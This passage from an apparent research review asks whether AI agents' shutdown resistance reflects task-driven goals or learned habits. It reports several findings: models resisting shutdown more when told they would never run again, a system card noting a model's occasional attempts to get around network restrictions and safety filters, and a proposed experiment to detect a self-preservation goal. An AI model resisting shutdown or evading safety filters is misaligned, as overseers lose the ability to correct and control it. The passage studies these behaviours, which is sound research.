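An agent with maths problems left to solve has a reason to stay on, because it can't solve them once it is off. This is the ordinary instrumental argument, and Chin likewise attributes the results to goals, tools and awareness of the situation rather than a survival instinct. An agent without a task lacks that reason. Shutdown tests therefore measure the effect of adding a goal, whereas this section is about the behaviour that remains without one.

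Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. This might reflect some concern with continuing to exist, but a permanent shutdown also removes any chance of finishing the maths problems later. Running the same script without the problems would help to distinguish these explanations.

Masumori and Ikegami's other main test also belongs in this group. They told agents to fetch a treasure, sometimes through poison that would kill them "soon". GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% when poison was in the way, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the poison every time. An agent that expects to die on the way may also expect to fail at the task, so GPT-4o's turning back doesn't show that it put survival first.

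When models break rules in ordinary use, they also seem to do so to complete the task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that the model occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or safety filters during internal use. The attempts it describes occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses and aimed to complete the user's task rather than pursue any independent goal.

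### Habits or goals?

The behaviour of untasked models has two main explanations. The models may be following habits learned from human text and later training, continuing with whatever is most likely in the situation. Or they may have stable goals of their own, which become visible when they have no instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4 happens to appear in four of these studies, so one can compare what the same model did in different surroundings.

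| Surroundings | What Claude Sonnet 4 did |
|---|---|
| Alone with notes and an operator | Studied or philosophised about itself in all three runs |
| In conversation with a copy of itself | Mainly discussed consciousness in 72% of conversations |
| In a folder of public-service records | Wrote a document about the records in about half of runs |
| On a grid with little energy and no food | Never attacked, and shared energy in about one trial in six |

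I think this favours habits over stable goals. The model summarised files when it had them and talked about itself when there was little else to talk about. A single stable goal, such as understanding the model's surroundings, would produce much the same pattern, but a goal this flexible would fit almost any behaviour.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn about this sort of reasoning in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes without considering duller explanations. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimp called Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Words like "explore" and "die" in a prompt could similarly cue an agent's behavior.

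Fine-tuning experiments also provide some direct evidence of how such habits form. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on recordings of completed tasks and measured how much attention each model paid to the task description. In 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment, most of the measured parts of the network paid less attention to the description by the end of training. In one case, a model correctly repeated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding into a drawer. Training of this kind can teach a model to take whatever step its surroundings suggest, and such a model would act in much the same way without a task. Training on random rewards also seems mostly to bring out habits that a model already has.

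The Claude pairs dropped the tasks they had invented, which is harder to reconcile with stable goals. If the models had been pursuing goals of their own, they would probably have made some progress in 30 free turns. Szeider's agents did stick with their projects for ten cycles, but they were given their notes and plans again at the start of each cycle, which could sustain a habit as well as a goal.

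The changes between generations don't settle the matter, because training could change a model's goals as easily as its habits. The models' own accounts don't settle it either. Szeider had all six models rate how much inner experience each run showed on a ten-point scale, and the same history could get anything from 1 to 9, depending on the model rating it.

A test could separate the two readings by giving a model no task, leaving it free to stop at any time, and including nothing in the prompt that suggests keeping itself running. The model would come across two programs that are about to shut down, one that keeps it running and another that has nothing to do with it. A habit of fixing whatever looks broken would lead it to rescue both about equally often. A goal of staying on would lead it to favour its own program, to look for another way when the obvious one is blocked, and to give up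 something useful, such as its saved notes, to succeed. The preference would also have to persist when the prompt is reworded, because much of the behaviour in these studies has changed with the wording.
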